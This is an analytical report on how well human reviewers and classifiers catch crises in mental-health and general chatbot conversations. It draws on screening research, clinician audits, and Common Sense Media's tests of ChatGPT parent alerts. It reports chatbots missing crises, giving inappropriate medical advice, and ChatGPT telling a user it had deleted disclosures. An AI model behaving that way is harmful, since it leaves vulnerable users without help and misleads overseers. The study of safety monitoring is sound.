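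Fatigue over a whole shift may be more serious than fatigue within a session. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Final reports corrected major errors in 2% of their readings from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% of earlier readings. A study of 2.9 million radiology examinations also found more major errors in longer shifts, later in shifts and under heavier workloads. Neither study concerned screening for a single rare disease, and cases that arrive late in a shift may differ from earlier ones, but the mammography results still offer little reassurance about reviewers who work long days.

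### Longer sessions at an airport

Baggage screeners have much less time per item than radiologists. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 20-minute limit on continuous screening was necessary. An airport security expert had told them that the limit probably came from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening.

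Buser and colleagues randomly assigned 41 screeners at an international airport to two groups for 18 weeks. One group of 22 worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes, while the other 19 kept to the usual sessions of about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Software inserted fictional threats into images of real bags, and the main measure was the share of these threats that the screeners caught.

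The hit rate was 85.5% in the group with longer sessions and 85.7% in the group with shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed level when screeners handled a low or average number of bags a minute, but fell over time when they handled many. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on.

Buser and colleagues cite a similar result by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), from sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 bags a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 87%, so their miss rate roughly doubled. The hit rate didn't fall at slower speeds. Both studies, however, measured workload by how many bags a screener got through per minute. A high number could mean that passengers were queuing or that the screener was rushing.

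The longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and were sometimes called away. Screeners said it became hard to continue after 39 minutes on average. The study therefore supports letting screeners decide when to stop within an hour, but it is weak evidence that they could all work for the full hour. However, *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* reports that security officers maintained their performance for an hour in a simulated task, with or without breaks.

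Fictional threats may also be easier to find than real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examined such images for visual artefacts and unrealistic scenes, at an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. The 2024 mammography study cites an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The testers may have hidden the items well, but the gap is a reason not to treat 85% as the hit rate for real weapons.

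### Why the field and the laboratory disagree

The simplest explanation is that radiologists control their own pace. A mammogram stays in view, unlike a double step on Mackworth's clock, so a radiologist whose attention lapses for a moment loses a few seconds rather than missing a cancer. The airport results fit this explanation, since the hit rate fell only when bags went by quickly.

Radiologists can also pause during a session. In the main English analysis, a gap of up to 20 minutes counted as part of the same session, although the results were similar when any gap over 10 minutes counted as a break. Reading times averaged 69 seconds per woman, nearly twice the median, so some cases took far longer than most. Radiologists may have spent some of that extra time on difficult cases and some of it resting.

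Expertise probably also helps. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and experts can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, so they can speed up without losing much accuracy. A reviewer can't take in a long conversation at a glance, so reading faster may reduce accuracy more.

People who cannot tolerate repetitive searching may leave these jobs or never take them, while laboratory volunteers are not filtered this way. In the airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. Choosing suitable people might therefore matter more than shortening sessions.

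Finally, the stakes are higher in real work, and earlier studies found that radiologists' performance in experiments did not predict their performance in the clinic well. This is a reason to give the English results more weight than the clock test, but it also weakens the comparison by Evans and colleagues, who used a laboratory session as their benchmark.

These explanations apply much less to rarity, because even a radiologist with unlimited time, years of experience and a strong wish to find cancer knows that the next woman screened is almost certainly healthy.

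### How these jobs compare with crisis review

| | Breast screening | Baggage screening | Crisis review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 0.3% to 1% | About 2% of images had a fictional threat in the airport study; real bombs are extremely rare | About 0.05% of all ChatGPT messages; much higher in a queue of flags |
| Time per item | About half a minute | About 4 seconds | Seconds for a message, minutes for a conversation |
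| Ground truth | Biopsy and later diagnoses | Certain for fictional threats | Mostly the judgment of other readers |
| Feedback | Regular audits and reviews of missed cancers | Immediate for fictional threats | Often none |
| Emotional load | Serious, but the images are not distressing in themselves | Mostly ordinary luggage | Accounts of despair, self-harm and violence |
| Urgency | Hours or days | Seconds | Minutes or hours for alerts, little for audits |

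The prevalence of crises in a reviewer's workload depends on how the company chooses which conversations reviewers read. In the earlier invented example, 8% of flagged conversations were real crises, at least eight times the rate of cancer in a screening clinic. The clinical result may therefore overstate the effect of rarity on someone reviewing flagged conversations, and it probably understates the effect on an auditor who reads conversations at random.

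Conversations also take longer to read than mammograms. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would read 60 in two hours, not 200, so the English results don't show how many conversations someone can read before getting worse. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in a batch, possibly because each scan contains more images than a mammogram. Long transcripts could have a similar effect.

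Researchers can measure radiologists' hit rates because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer. Crisis review has no equivalent test. A chatbot company could copy the planted-case method with transcripts on which several clinicians agree, but these would tend to be the clearer cases, so the results would be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch veiled signals.

Feedback might help radiologists and airport screeners keep their skills. Every month, English screening centres review cancers diagnosed between screenings, and readers take a test set once a year. Baggage screeners learn immediately whether they caught a fictional threat. But feedback doesn't always help people catch rare targets. In an experiment by Weatherford et al. (2021), untrained people compared faces with ID cards and were more likely to accept a fake when only 10% of the cards were fake. Feedback on their performance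 made this worse, perhaps because it confirmed that fakes were rare.

None of these field studies tested whether disturbing material makes people miss more. Buser and colleagues did ask screeners about stress, and those with longer sessions reported no more distress and somewhat more engagement. Reading suicidal conversations for two hours could affect a reviewer quite differently from screening bags for that long, either by exhausting them or by making each message seem less alarming than the last.

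Urgency may be the most important difference between radiologists and reviewers of AI conversations in how fatigue affects them. Radiologists in the English trial could usually read a mammogram at their own pace, while a reviewer with a one-hour target and a growing queue may have to hurry. That reviewer could be more like a baggage screener on a busy morning, for whom time on task did matter.

### Rarity or fatigue

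Field studies support an effect of rarity more strongly than a decline during a session, although the evidence for rarity comes from far fewer cases. Hit rates in the clinic and the test session differed by 18 percentage points. The clearest evidence of a decline during a session comes from Norway, where the hit rate fell by one point between the 10th and 60th woman and by six points between the 10th and 300th. Even if rarity caused only a third of the 18-point gap, its effect would be about as large as the six-point decline.

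Some apparent fatigue may be an effect of how rare targets are, as Craig argued about laboratory vigilance tasks. Backmann and colleagues suggest the same for radiologists, which would explain why readers in England became quicker and stricter about what they flagged without becoming clearly worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

If so, a break may make people readier to flag cases as well as letting them rest. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of sessions that followed an overnight break, compared with 4.7% when sessions after shorter breaks were included. Because these early recalls were mostly false alarms, the 2024 study recommends letting radiologists read up to 200 women's mammograms without interruption if they wish. A crisis team that worries more about misses might instead schedule more breaks, on the theory that a reviewer who has just come back is readier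 to escalate a doubtful conversation.

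## Clinicians who supervise or audit mental-health chatbots

Some clinicians already read people's conversations with chatbots for signs of danger, in clinical trials and in audits. Their work is better evidence about crisis review than mammogram or luggage screening is. But the share of crises they catch is still mostly unknown, because researchers tend to treat the clinicians' judgment as correct and measure the software against it.

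### A trial in which staff read every message

Researchers at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Michael Heinz and his colleagues tested it on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and published the results as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). The 106 people with access to the chatbot sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

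Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. A blog post, *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), adds that trained clinicians examined the chatbot's replies. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the aim as checking that the software followed good therapeutic practice. The reviewers were therefore looking for bad replies as well as users in danger, and nearly half of their actions concerned the replies.

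They seem to have read the replies after participants had received them, since they dealt with bad ones by contacting the participant. A harmful reply could therefore do damage before any reviewer saw it.

The 15 interventions aren't enough to calculate the share of crises the staff caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. A missed crisis would have gone unnoticed unless the participant later told someone or came to harm. Measuring that share would have required a second team to reread the conversations without knowing what the first had found. Misses are plausible because signals that called for action were rare even among these participants, with about one safety intervention for every 1,800 messages.

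The trial also had advantages that a large service would lack. Its readers included a leader of the research, who had strong reasons to read carefully, staff could contact the participants, and the amount of text was manageable. If a message and its reply take 20 seconds to read, one participant's conversations take about an hour and a half, and all 106 participants' take about 150 hours. A service with a million users who were equally active over four weeks would need about 9,000 full-time readers. Any company of that size would use a filter instead, so its reviewers would be doing a different job from Jacobson's. Heinz told MedPath that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health care without oversight.

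### Moderators and software watching the same chats

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* covers a much larger service, where human moderators and an AI model both screened about 170,000 live chats for suicidal thoughts. The chats were between people, so applying the results to conversations with AI is an inference.

The moderators and the model both flagged a concern in 12,602 chats. The model alone flagged 14,735, and the moderators alone flagged 1,799. They agreed on 90% of all chats, mostly because neither flagged anything in the great majority of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.55.

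The study treats the moderators' judgment as correct, so it counts all 14,735 flags that only the model raised as false alarms, which gives the model a precision of 46%. But some of those flags may have been crises that the moderators overlooked. If one in ten was, the moderators caught at most 91% of crises, and if one in three was, they caught at most 75%. The researchers used a second language model to check the moderators' decisions, and the results supported the view that suicidal thoughts were present when moderators started the risk procedure. This is evidence that moderators raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many crises they missed.

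### Three failures in 20,000 conversations

In January 2026, Slingshot published an audit of its therapy chatbot, Ash. The audit used software to choose what clinicians read. Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, summarizes it in *Chatbot Safety*.

A language model acting as a judge flagged about 800 of 20,000 conversations for suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's live classifier had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were high-risk. In 77 of those 80, Ash had responded appropriately even though the classifier had not flagged the conversation. In the remaining three, the user had mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and got no crisis response.

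Insel reports this as 3 "false negatives" in 800, or 0.38%. The same three failures would give a higher or lower rate with a different denominator.

| Calculation | Result | What the denominator contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20,000 | 0.015% | Every conversation in the audit, nearly all of them harmless |
| 3 in 800 | 0.38% | Conversations the judge flagged, including 264 that clinicians decided were not high-risk |
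| 3 in 536 | 0.56% | Crises the audit found, if all 456 that the classifier caught were real |
| 3 in 80 | 3.8% | Crises that the classifier missed and clinicians confirmed |

The third row is the closest to a miss rate for the whole system, but it covers only the crises that the judge found. The classifier alone did considerably worse than the whole system, missing 80 of at most 536 crises, or at least 15%. Ash's own replies made up for nearly all of those misses.

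None of the four figures includes crises among the 19,200 conversations that the judge passed over, because clinicians didn't review those in this part of the audit. Insel acknowledges this gap. If one in 1,000 of them contained a crisis, there would be about 19 more crises. Ash may have responded well to most of these, as it did in 77 of the 80 cases above, but it could well have missed a crisis that both the classifier and the judge missed.

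The clinicians' capacity also affected which conversations they read. Slingshot ran the judge four times on each conversation. For the first 10,000 conversations, from September 2025, one vote was enough to send clinicians a conversation the classifier hadn't flagged. This produced more false positives than they could keep up with, so Slingshot required three votes for the 10,000 conversations from December. As a result, clinicians didn't read unflagged December conversations with one or two votes, which they would have read under the September rule.

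### Reading what the software passed over

Slingshot added a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations in a later version of the audit. Clinicians read the sample without knowing the software's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six conversations. The judge had given all six at least three votes, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each.

This is good news, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's hit rate runs from 54% to 100%. For Ash's failures, Slingshot used the rule of three, by which the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* if a random sample of *n* contains no failures. With 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%. Because crises made up only 1% of the sample, a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean that half of the people in crisis got no crisis response.

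Rarer crises require a much larger sample. The table assumes that one conversation in 1,000 contains a crisis and that a clinician reads each conversation in two minutes. The last column applies to a detector or reviewer with a measured hit rate of 80%.

| Random conversations read | Expected crises | Chance of finding none | Reading time | Margin of error on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.6 | 55% | 20 hours | – |
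| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 100 hours | – |
| 20,000 | 20 | Almost zero | 667 hours | ±18 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost zero | 3,333 hours | ±8 points |

An auditor who already knows what is in the flagged conversations can save a little time by sampling only the unflagged ones, but a good classifier leaves very few crises there. In the earlier example of a classifier that catches 90% of crises, about one unflagged conversation in 9,900 contains a crisis. The auditor would have to read nearly 30,000 of them, or about 1,000 hours' worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed crisis.

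Auditors use their reading time more efficiently when they read many borderline conversations and fewer that look harmless, then weight the results to match the whole set. Slingshot partly did this in its September batch, where clinicians read conversations that fell just below the later threshold. Auditors still need to read a random sample of the conversations that no run of the judge marked as suspicious, because a completely unfamiliar kind of crisis would be among them.

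Random samples are much more informative about common failures. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied a German chatbot that answers questions about the disease. A language model rated 1,803 of its first 2,035 conversations as good. Two neurologists then read 100 of these, 50 each, and the review confirmed clinically critical errors in four, such as an unsuitable drug recommendation. If that 4% holds for all 1,803, about 72 contained such an error, with a plausible range of 29 to 177. Experts who reviewed the flagged conversations had confirmed only five critical events.

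Three of those five involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In one of the three, the chatbot offered no crisis contacts or other direct support to a person recently diagnosed with Parkinson's. The random sample of 100 contained no further cases like this, but suicidal conversations were so rare in the whole collection that the sample was far too small to show how many the software had missed.

Nobody could help that user because the chatbot's operators had no live monitoring, they ran the software's review only after the 129-day study, and users were anonymous. Lange and colleagues considered ending anonymity but kept it because it makes people more willing to raise things they are ashamed of. The operators strengthened the crisis instructions, and when they retested the conversation, the chatbot gave the intended emergency response.

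### Cutting misses from 87% to zero

A company can also reduce misses by telling its software to flag weaker signs of danger. In one experiment, five clinical experts independently labelled each of 200 segments of real conversations from a mental-health chatbot for suicide or crisis risk. The researchers then gave one language model five sets of instructions, each making it more sensitive than the last. The least sensitive version missed 87% of the crises identified by the clinicians' consensus and the most sensitive missed none, but false alarms rose with sensitivity.

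The researchers didn't retrain the model between versions, so most of the change is probably in its criterion. If a company publishes only its detector's miss rate, the public therefore learns mostly about a setting the company chose.

Missing zero crises in this test is still consistent with a true miss rate of around 3%, if the set had about 90 crises. The second most sensitive version caught 98.9% of crises, which is possible in a set of 200 segments only if at least 87 were crises. Crises were therefore hundreds of times as common as in everyday traffic, where the detector's precision would be much lower.

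The researchers suggested letting a very sensitive detector switch the chatbot into a more cautious emergency mode, in which it keeps supporting the user. A false alarm then does little harm. If every alarm went to a clinician instead, the clinician would have to review a long queue of mostly harmless conversations, which would affect their attention and criterion in the ways the earlier experiments found.

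The model tended to make mistakes on segments that the clinicians had disagreed about, so some of those mistakes may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous text.

### How far clinicians agree

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested how closely clinicians agreed about 90 simulated conversations, in which one language model played a user and another played the chatbot. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it noticed possible risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

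All three raters gave the same rating 74.7% of the time and split two to one in 25.1% of cases, so any given pair agreed about 83% of the time on average. They scored 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They worked for the same company, trained together, used a form with 30 defined items, and got feedback on their consistency after every 30 conversations. Clinicians without these advantages would probably agree less.

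The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI did agree less, differing in up to 29% of cases. If they called about half of the replies desirable, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The conversations were serious and difficult, so they would probably produce more disagreement than typical ones.

Raters may agree more easily on whether someone is in danger than on whether a reply was good. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that three language models agreed on whether a crisis was present in all but 204 of 3,000 items (alpha 0.80), and that they agreed less on how well the chatbot had handled it. Still, Claude flagged 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 only 10.7%. At those rates, a company screening a million items would send its reviewers 55,000 more if it used Claude instead of GPT-5. Language models may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence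 than agreement among clinicians.

Some disagreement comes from the definition of a crisis. The instructions for Ash's judge give "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" as an example of distress that it shouldn't flag without further evidence that the person is thinking about death. The study of delusional chat logs classified as suicidal a message that began with almost the same words. Two careful readers using these definitions could disagree about that line even if neither overlooked anything.

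The same instructions treat a user's promise not to act on suicidal thoughts as strong evidence of safety. Most people who make such a promise probably mean it, so the rule prevents many false alarms. But as Insel notes, most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, so the rule could also lead a reader to dismiss some users in the greatest danger.

A transcript may also lack the information a reviewer needs to judge whether the user was at risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated whether the chatbot confirmed the risk. In 53% of those ratings, they faulted it for failing to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Unlike a therapist, a reviewer who reads the conversation afterwards can't ask the user these questions if the chatbot didn't.

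### What disagreement does to a measured hit rate

Researchers need labels to measure a reviewer's hit rate, and wrong labels can make a good reviewer look bad. Suppose a clinician who labels conversations recognises 90% of crises and mistakes 1% of harmless conversations for crises. If researchers use those labels to score a reviewer who is always right, they will count a missed crisis each time the clinician labelled a harmless conversation as a crisis.

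| | Test set with many crises | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real crises | 500 | 10 |
| Conversations the clinician labels as crises | 455 | 109 |
| Real crises among those | 450 | 9 |
| Measured hit rate of the perfect reviewer | 99% | 8% |

In the random sample, the clinician mistakenly labels a small share of the harmless conversations as crises, but these 100 mistakes outnumber the real crises by ten to one. The perfect reviewer correctly dismisses all 100, and the researchers, who score reviewers against the clinician's labels, record each dismissal as a miss.

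A second clinician could check every conversation that the first labelled as a crisis. If the two make mistakes independently, only about one wrong label would remain, and the perfect reviewer's measured hit rate would rise to about 89%. But clinicians are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous messages, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second clinician also wouldn't see the crisis that the first missed, and might wrongly reject a real one. Slingshot had two psychologists read each conversation and a third settle disagreements, which is a sensible precaution against labelling mistakes.

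Consensus labels from a group of clinicians can also make software look better than an individual clinician. Bentley and colleagues found that a language model agreed with the clinicians' consensus slightly more (0.81) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). A consensus reduces the effect of individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single colleague is. A fair comparison would score each clinician against a consensus of the others.

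Researchers can avoid part of the problem by writing the crises themselves. Szoke and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026), had three clinicians write 100 therapy conversations with both obvious and subtle signs of risk. A monitoring program caught between 55% and 100% of cases in each of eight categories of risky or inappropriate behaviour, and did particularly well on users' self-harm. But human coders still decided the correct answers by consensus. Readers can also disagree about invented cases. The clinicians who worked with Bentley gave mixed ratings of how well the simulated users conveyed the intended level of risk.

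A company that measures its reviewers could report separate hit rates for conversations where all the clinicians agreed and those where they split. Missing a crisis that every clinician recognised is clearly a failure. When the clinicians split two to one, a reviewer who missed the crisis may have made the same judgment as a competent therapist, so the company has to decide whether it wants such cases escalated before it counts the miss as a failure.

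## Review teams at chatbot companies and in schools

Review teams at chatbot companies deal with far more people than clinicians in trials and audits do, but the companies publish much less about how well the teams perform. OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. The main outside evidence about that process comes from testers who posed as teenagers in crisis to see whether anyone would alert the parents.

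### OpenAI's alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI began sending safety alerts to parents in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. A parent and a teenager must first agree to link their accounts. Software then looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what the software finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification.

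OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. That implies a low threshold for alerts, but OpenAI has not said how many needless alerts it would accept for each real one.

OpenAI has since announced alerts to parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026) and added alerts about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check every alert about self-harm or disordered eating before it is sent, but the review of deactivated accounts may work differently.

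Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, offers similar alerts for adults. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notification. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that conversations go to these reviewers only after the user has received the warning.

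The warning may prompt someone to call the contact, which would be better than an alert. It also gives them a chance to prevent the alert by removing the contact, which users can do at any time. A teenager can also stop alerts by unlinking from a parent, although the parent learns that the accounts are no longer linked.

The notifications contain little detail. OpenAI's sample says that the person discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, with a request to check in but no quotations from the chat. Omitting quotations protects the user's privacy and may make people more willing to sign up. But even if the reviewer has read that the person plans to act tonight, the contact cannot tell from the message whether to leave work immediately or phone after dinner.

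OpenAI's one-hour target for reviewing these notifications seems to start when software flags the conversation, because reviewers cannot begin before then. If the software takes two days to recognise a crisis and a reviewer then responds in 40 minutes, the company meets its target even though the family hears two days late.

OpenAI's process for threats to other people has more stages. A first reviewer can refer a worrying case for deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria and can consult mental health experts. OpenAI also lets banned users appeal, which can reveal some false alarms but not the threats that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

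### How large the queue might be

OpenAI says its alert team is small but doesn't give a number. A rough calculation suggests that the team could not review every ChatGPT user who shows signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that would be about 1.5 million people each week. At two minutes per person, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours a week, or 1,250 full-time reviewers.

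But most of those people probably have no linked parent or trusted contact, so OpenAI would have nobody to alert. If 1% of them had one, the work would shrink to 500 hours a week, which 12 or 13 people could do. The workload depends heavily on how many people sign up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, suggested that someone in crisis may struggle to set up Trusted Contact. Making it easier to find would protect more people, but it would also lengthen the queue, so OpenAI would need more reviewers to meet its one-hour target.

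The two-minute figure is an assumption, and reviewing a long conversation could easily take ten minutes. A team that must answer within an hour also needs people on duty at night, when it may have few alerts or a sudden run of them. The average number of hours therefore understates how many reviewers it needs.

### What other companies disclose

Meta began alerting parents about teenagers' conversations with its AI in July 2026. Its process resembles OpenAI's. A dedicated AI system identifies high-risk conversations, and a person reviews each one before the company sends an alert, according to Good Morning America. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some alerts will be needless.

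This rule should make the reviewer's decision easier, because a reviewer who can't tell whether "I'm done with everything" is about an exam or about life can send an alert without settling the question first.

Anthropic's helpline banner, by contrast, appears without human review. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people read some conversations to improve its services. This is the same kind of work as OpenAI's Project Lily, not a search for people in danger. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, shows users a helpline when they mention suicide and offers parents a weekly summary of their child's activity that leaves out the chats themselves. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

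None of these five companies publishes the size of its review queue, the precision of its flags, its reviewers' hit rate or the time they spend on each case. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked OpenAI for related information, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one when it should. A company might reasonably keep its detection rules secret so that people cannot evade them, but publishing the share of flags that reviewers confirm, or the median time to an alert, would reveal little about those rules.

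### Testers posing as teenagers in crisis

The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Its testers created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent account before starting any conversation.

The testers invented four teenagers. One was suicidal, one was injuring herself, and two had eating disorders. The testers held conversations of four lengths as each teenager: under 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes. For two of the teenagers, they also held hour-long conversations. All four teenagers disclosed their problems explicitly from the first few exchanges. The suicidal girl, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, asked for a plan to end her life and said nothing would change her mind. No parent account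 received an alert, within an hour or later.

The testers did receive alerts on two accounts they had used for a much wider set of mental health prompts. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| | New accounts | Older account, before ChatGPT for Teens | Older account, after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One conversation of up to an hour each | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts |
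| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures throughout | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | None | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | – | 3 hours and 3 days | Within the hour |

A parent needs to learn that a child is in danger but doesn't need hundreds of messages about it, so four alerts for 792 serious prompts shouldn't be read as a 0.5% hit rate. However, the testers kept raising suicide, self-harm and eating disorders after the alerts, and the parent heard nothing more. One alert came three days late, and because the alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, a parent could have assumed the danger had just arisen.

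OpenAI objected that alerts can go out only after parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours. A spokesperson said in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and that none had produced a timely alert. It did not say how many were in each group. The result would be serious evidence against the alerts if ten accounts had been linked long enough, but much weaker evidence if only two had.

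The three-hour delay is itself a weakness, because a frightened parent might persuade a teenager to link accounts on the evening of a crisis and then take the absence of alerts as reassurance. After the test, OpenAI changed its help page to warn that alerts may not work for up to a few hours after linking.

A second problem is that OpenAI announced its eating disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September. Common Sense Media began its post-launch tests on 25 August, so any conversations its testers had about eating disorders before 10 September could not have produced an alert, however well the reviewers worked. A parent who had read the August announcement could not have known that the alerts were still off.

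### Why the new accounts got no alerts

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how severe a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has spent months using ChatGPT for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time may be no better protected than someone with a new account.

The alert dates make this less certain. The testers received the later suicide alert on 28 August, three days after post-launch testing began. Unless they had already been using that account, it had only a few days of history. The eating disorder alert arrived on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that feature on, so it could hardly have come much sooner.

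Luck might also explain part of the difference. The two older accounts produced about one alert for every 200 serious prompts. Suppose account history made no difference, so that serious prompts on new accounts triggered alerts at the same rate. If 12 new accounts sent 30 such prompts each, there would still be a 16% chance of getting no alerts. But if OpenAI avoids sending repeated alerts to the same parent, the chance per prompt must be higher than one in 200 before the first alert, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

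The test also cannot show whether the software or the reviewers failed. If the software did not flag a conversation, no reviewer had a chance to read it. If it did, a reviewer may have dismissed the conversation as a test or a story, not reached it in the queue, or approved an alert that could not be sent because the link was not yet active. The parent account would look the same in each case. The alert that came three days late is just as hard to interpret, because the software may have waited for more evidence or the reviewers may have had a backlog.

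These explanations call for different remedies. Hiring more reviewers would help with a backlog but not with conversations that the software never flags. Making the software more sensitive would catch more of those conversations but could make a backlog worse.

OpenAI could settle the question from its own records by checking whether and when the software flagged each test account and what the reviewer decided. Outsiders could answer part of it by testing Trusted Contact. ChatGPT warns users of that feature when a conversation may go to a reviewer, so a tester who saw no warning would know that the software had not flagged the conversation. If a warning appeared but the contact heard nothing, the failure came later, either in the review or in sending the notification.

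Testing of this kind takes up time that reviewers could spend on real conversations instead of an invented girl's. Reviewers who learn that testers are active might also become more likely to dismiss extreme conversations from new accounts. These effects are small for a dozen accounts, but they would matter if many organisations ran large tests without telling the company.

### What the chatbot leaves for the reviewer

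Common Sense Media also tested how ChatGPT replied to the same prompts before and after the launch. Before the launch, its replies pointed to a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource in 77% of the cases that warranted one, compared with 74% afterwards. The replies more often encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult after the launch, in 94% of cases compared with 87% before. OpenAI responded that its own larger set of data showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

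ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Only 13% of its replies to the serious prompts contained one, down from nearly all before. The earlier questions were usually safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. Without them, reviewers may no longer be able to tell from the transcript how urgent the danger is. However, the testers sent a fixed set of prompts, so a real teenager's longer conversation might still reveal it.

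Reviewers may also have to decide whether to believe someone who takes a disclosure back. One tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget the disclosures. ChatGPT replied that it had removed them from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A reviewer who saw only the end of that conversation could easily dismiss it.

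### Apps that telephone a parent

Some smaller services respond much faster. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) tested five apps with more than 3,100 exchanges. Two of them, Alongside and Sonar, are offered through schools and combine AI with human staff. When testers simulated a crisis, a trained person from each service phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The testers rated another app, Wysa, an unacceptable risk, partly because no person would step in if something went wrong.

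A phone call has advantages over an email sent at the same moment. The caller knows the parent has received the message, can explain how urgent it is, and can ask whether the child is at home. A parent might not open an email until morning.

Alongside and Sonar also have an easier job than OpenAI. A service with 10,000 students would have about 15 a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning if the rate were the same as ChatGPT's. The number is probably higher, since students go to these apps for mental health help, but a small staff could still phone every family. Students also expect these apps to deal with distress, while ChatGPT's reviewers have to find it among conversations about things like homework and recipes.

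The result shows that people can respond quickly, but not how reliable these services are. The simulated crises were meant to warrant a response, so this part of the test could not distinguish a reliable service from one that phones a parent after every sad message.

### Monitoring software in schools

Schools began using human reviewers to find people in danger before chatbot companies did. Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed sell software that scans what students write or search for on school accounts and devices, which can include their messages to chatbots. All three offer some human review of alerts before sending them to a school.

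*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies. Of these, 71% advertised using AI to flag worrying activity, but only 43% advertised a human review team. Where a company has no such team, a school counsellor or administrator is the first person to read the flag.

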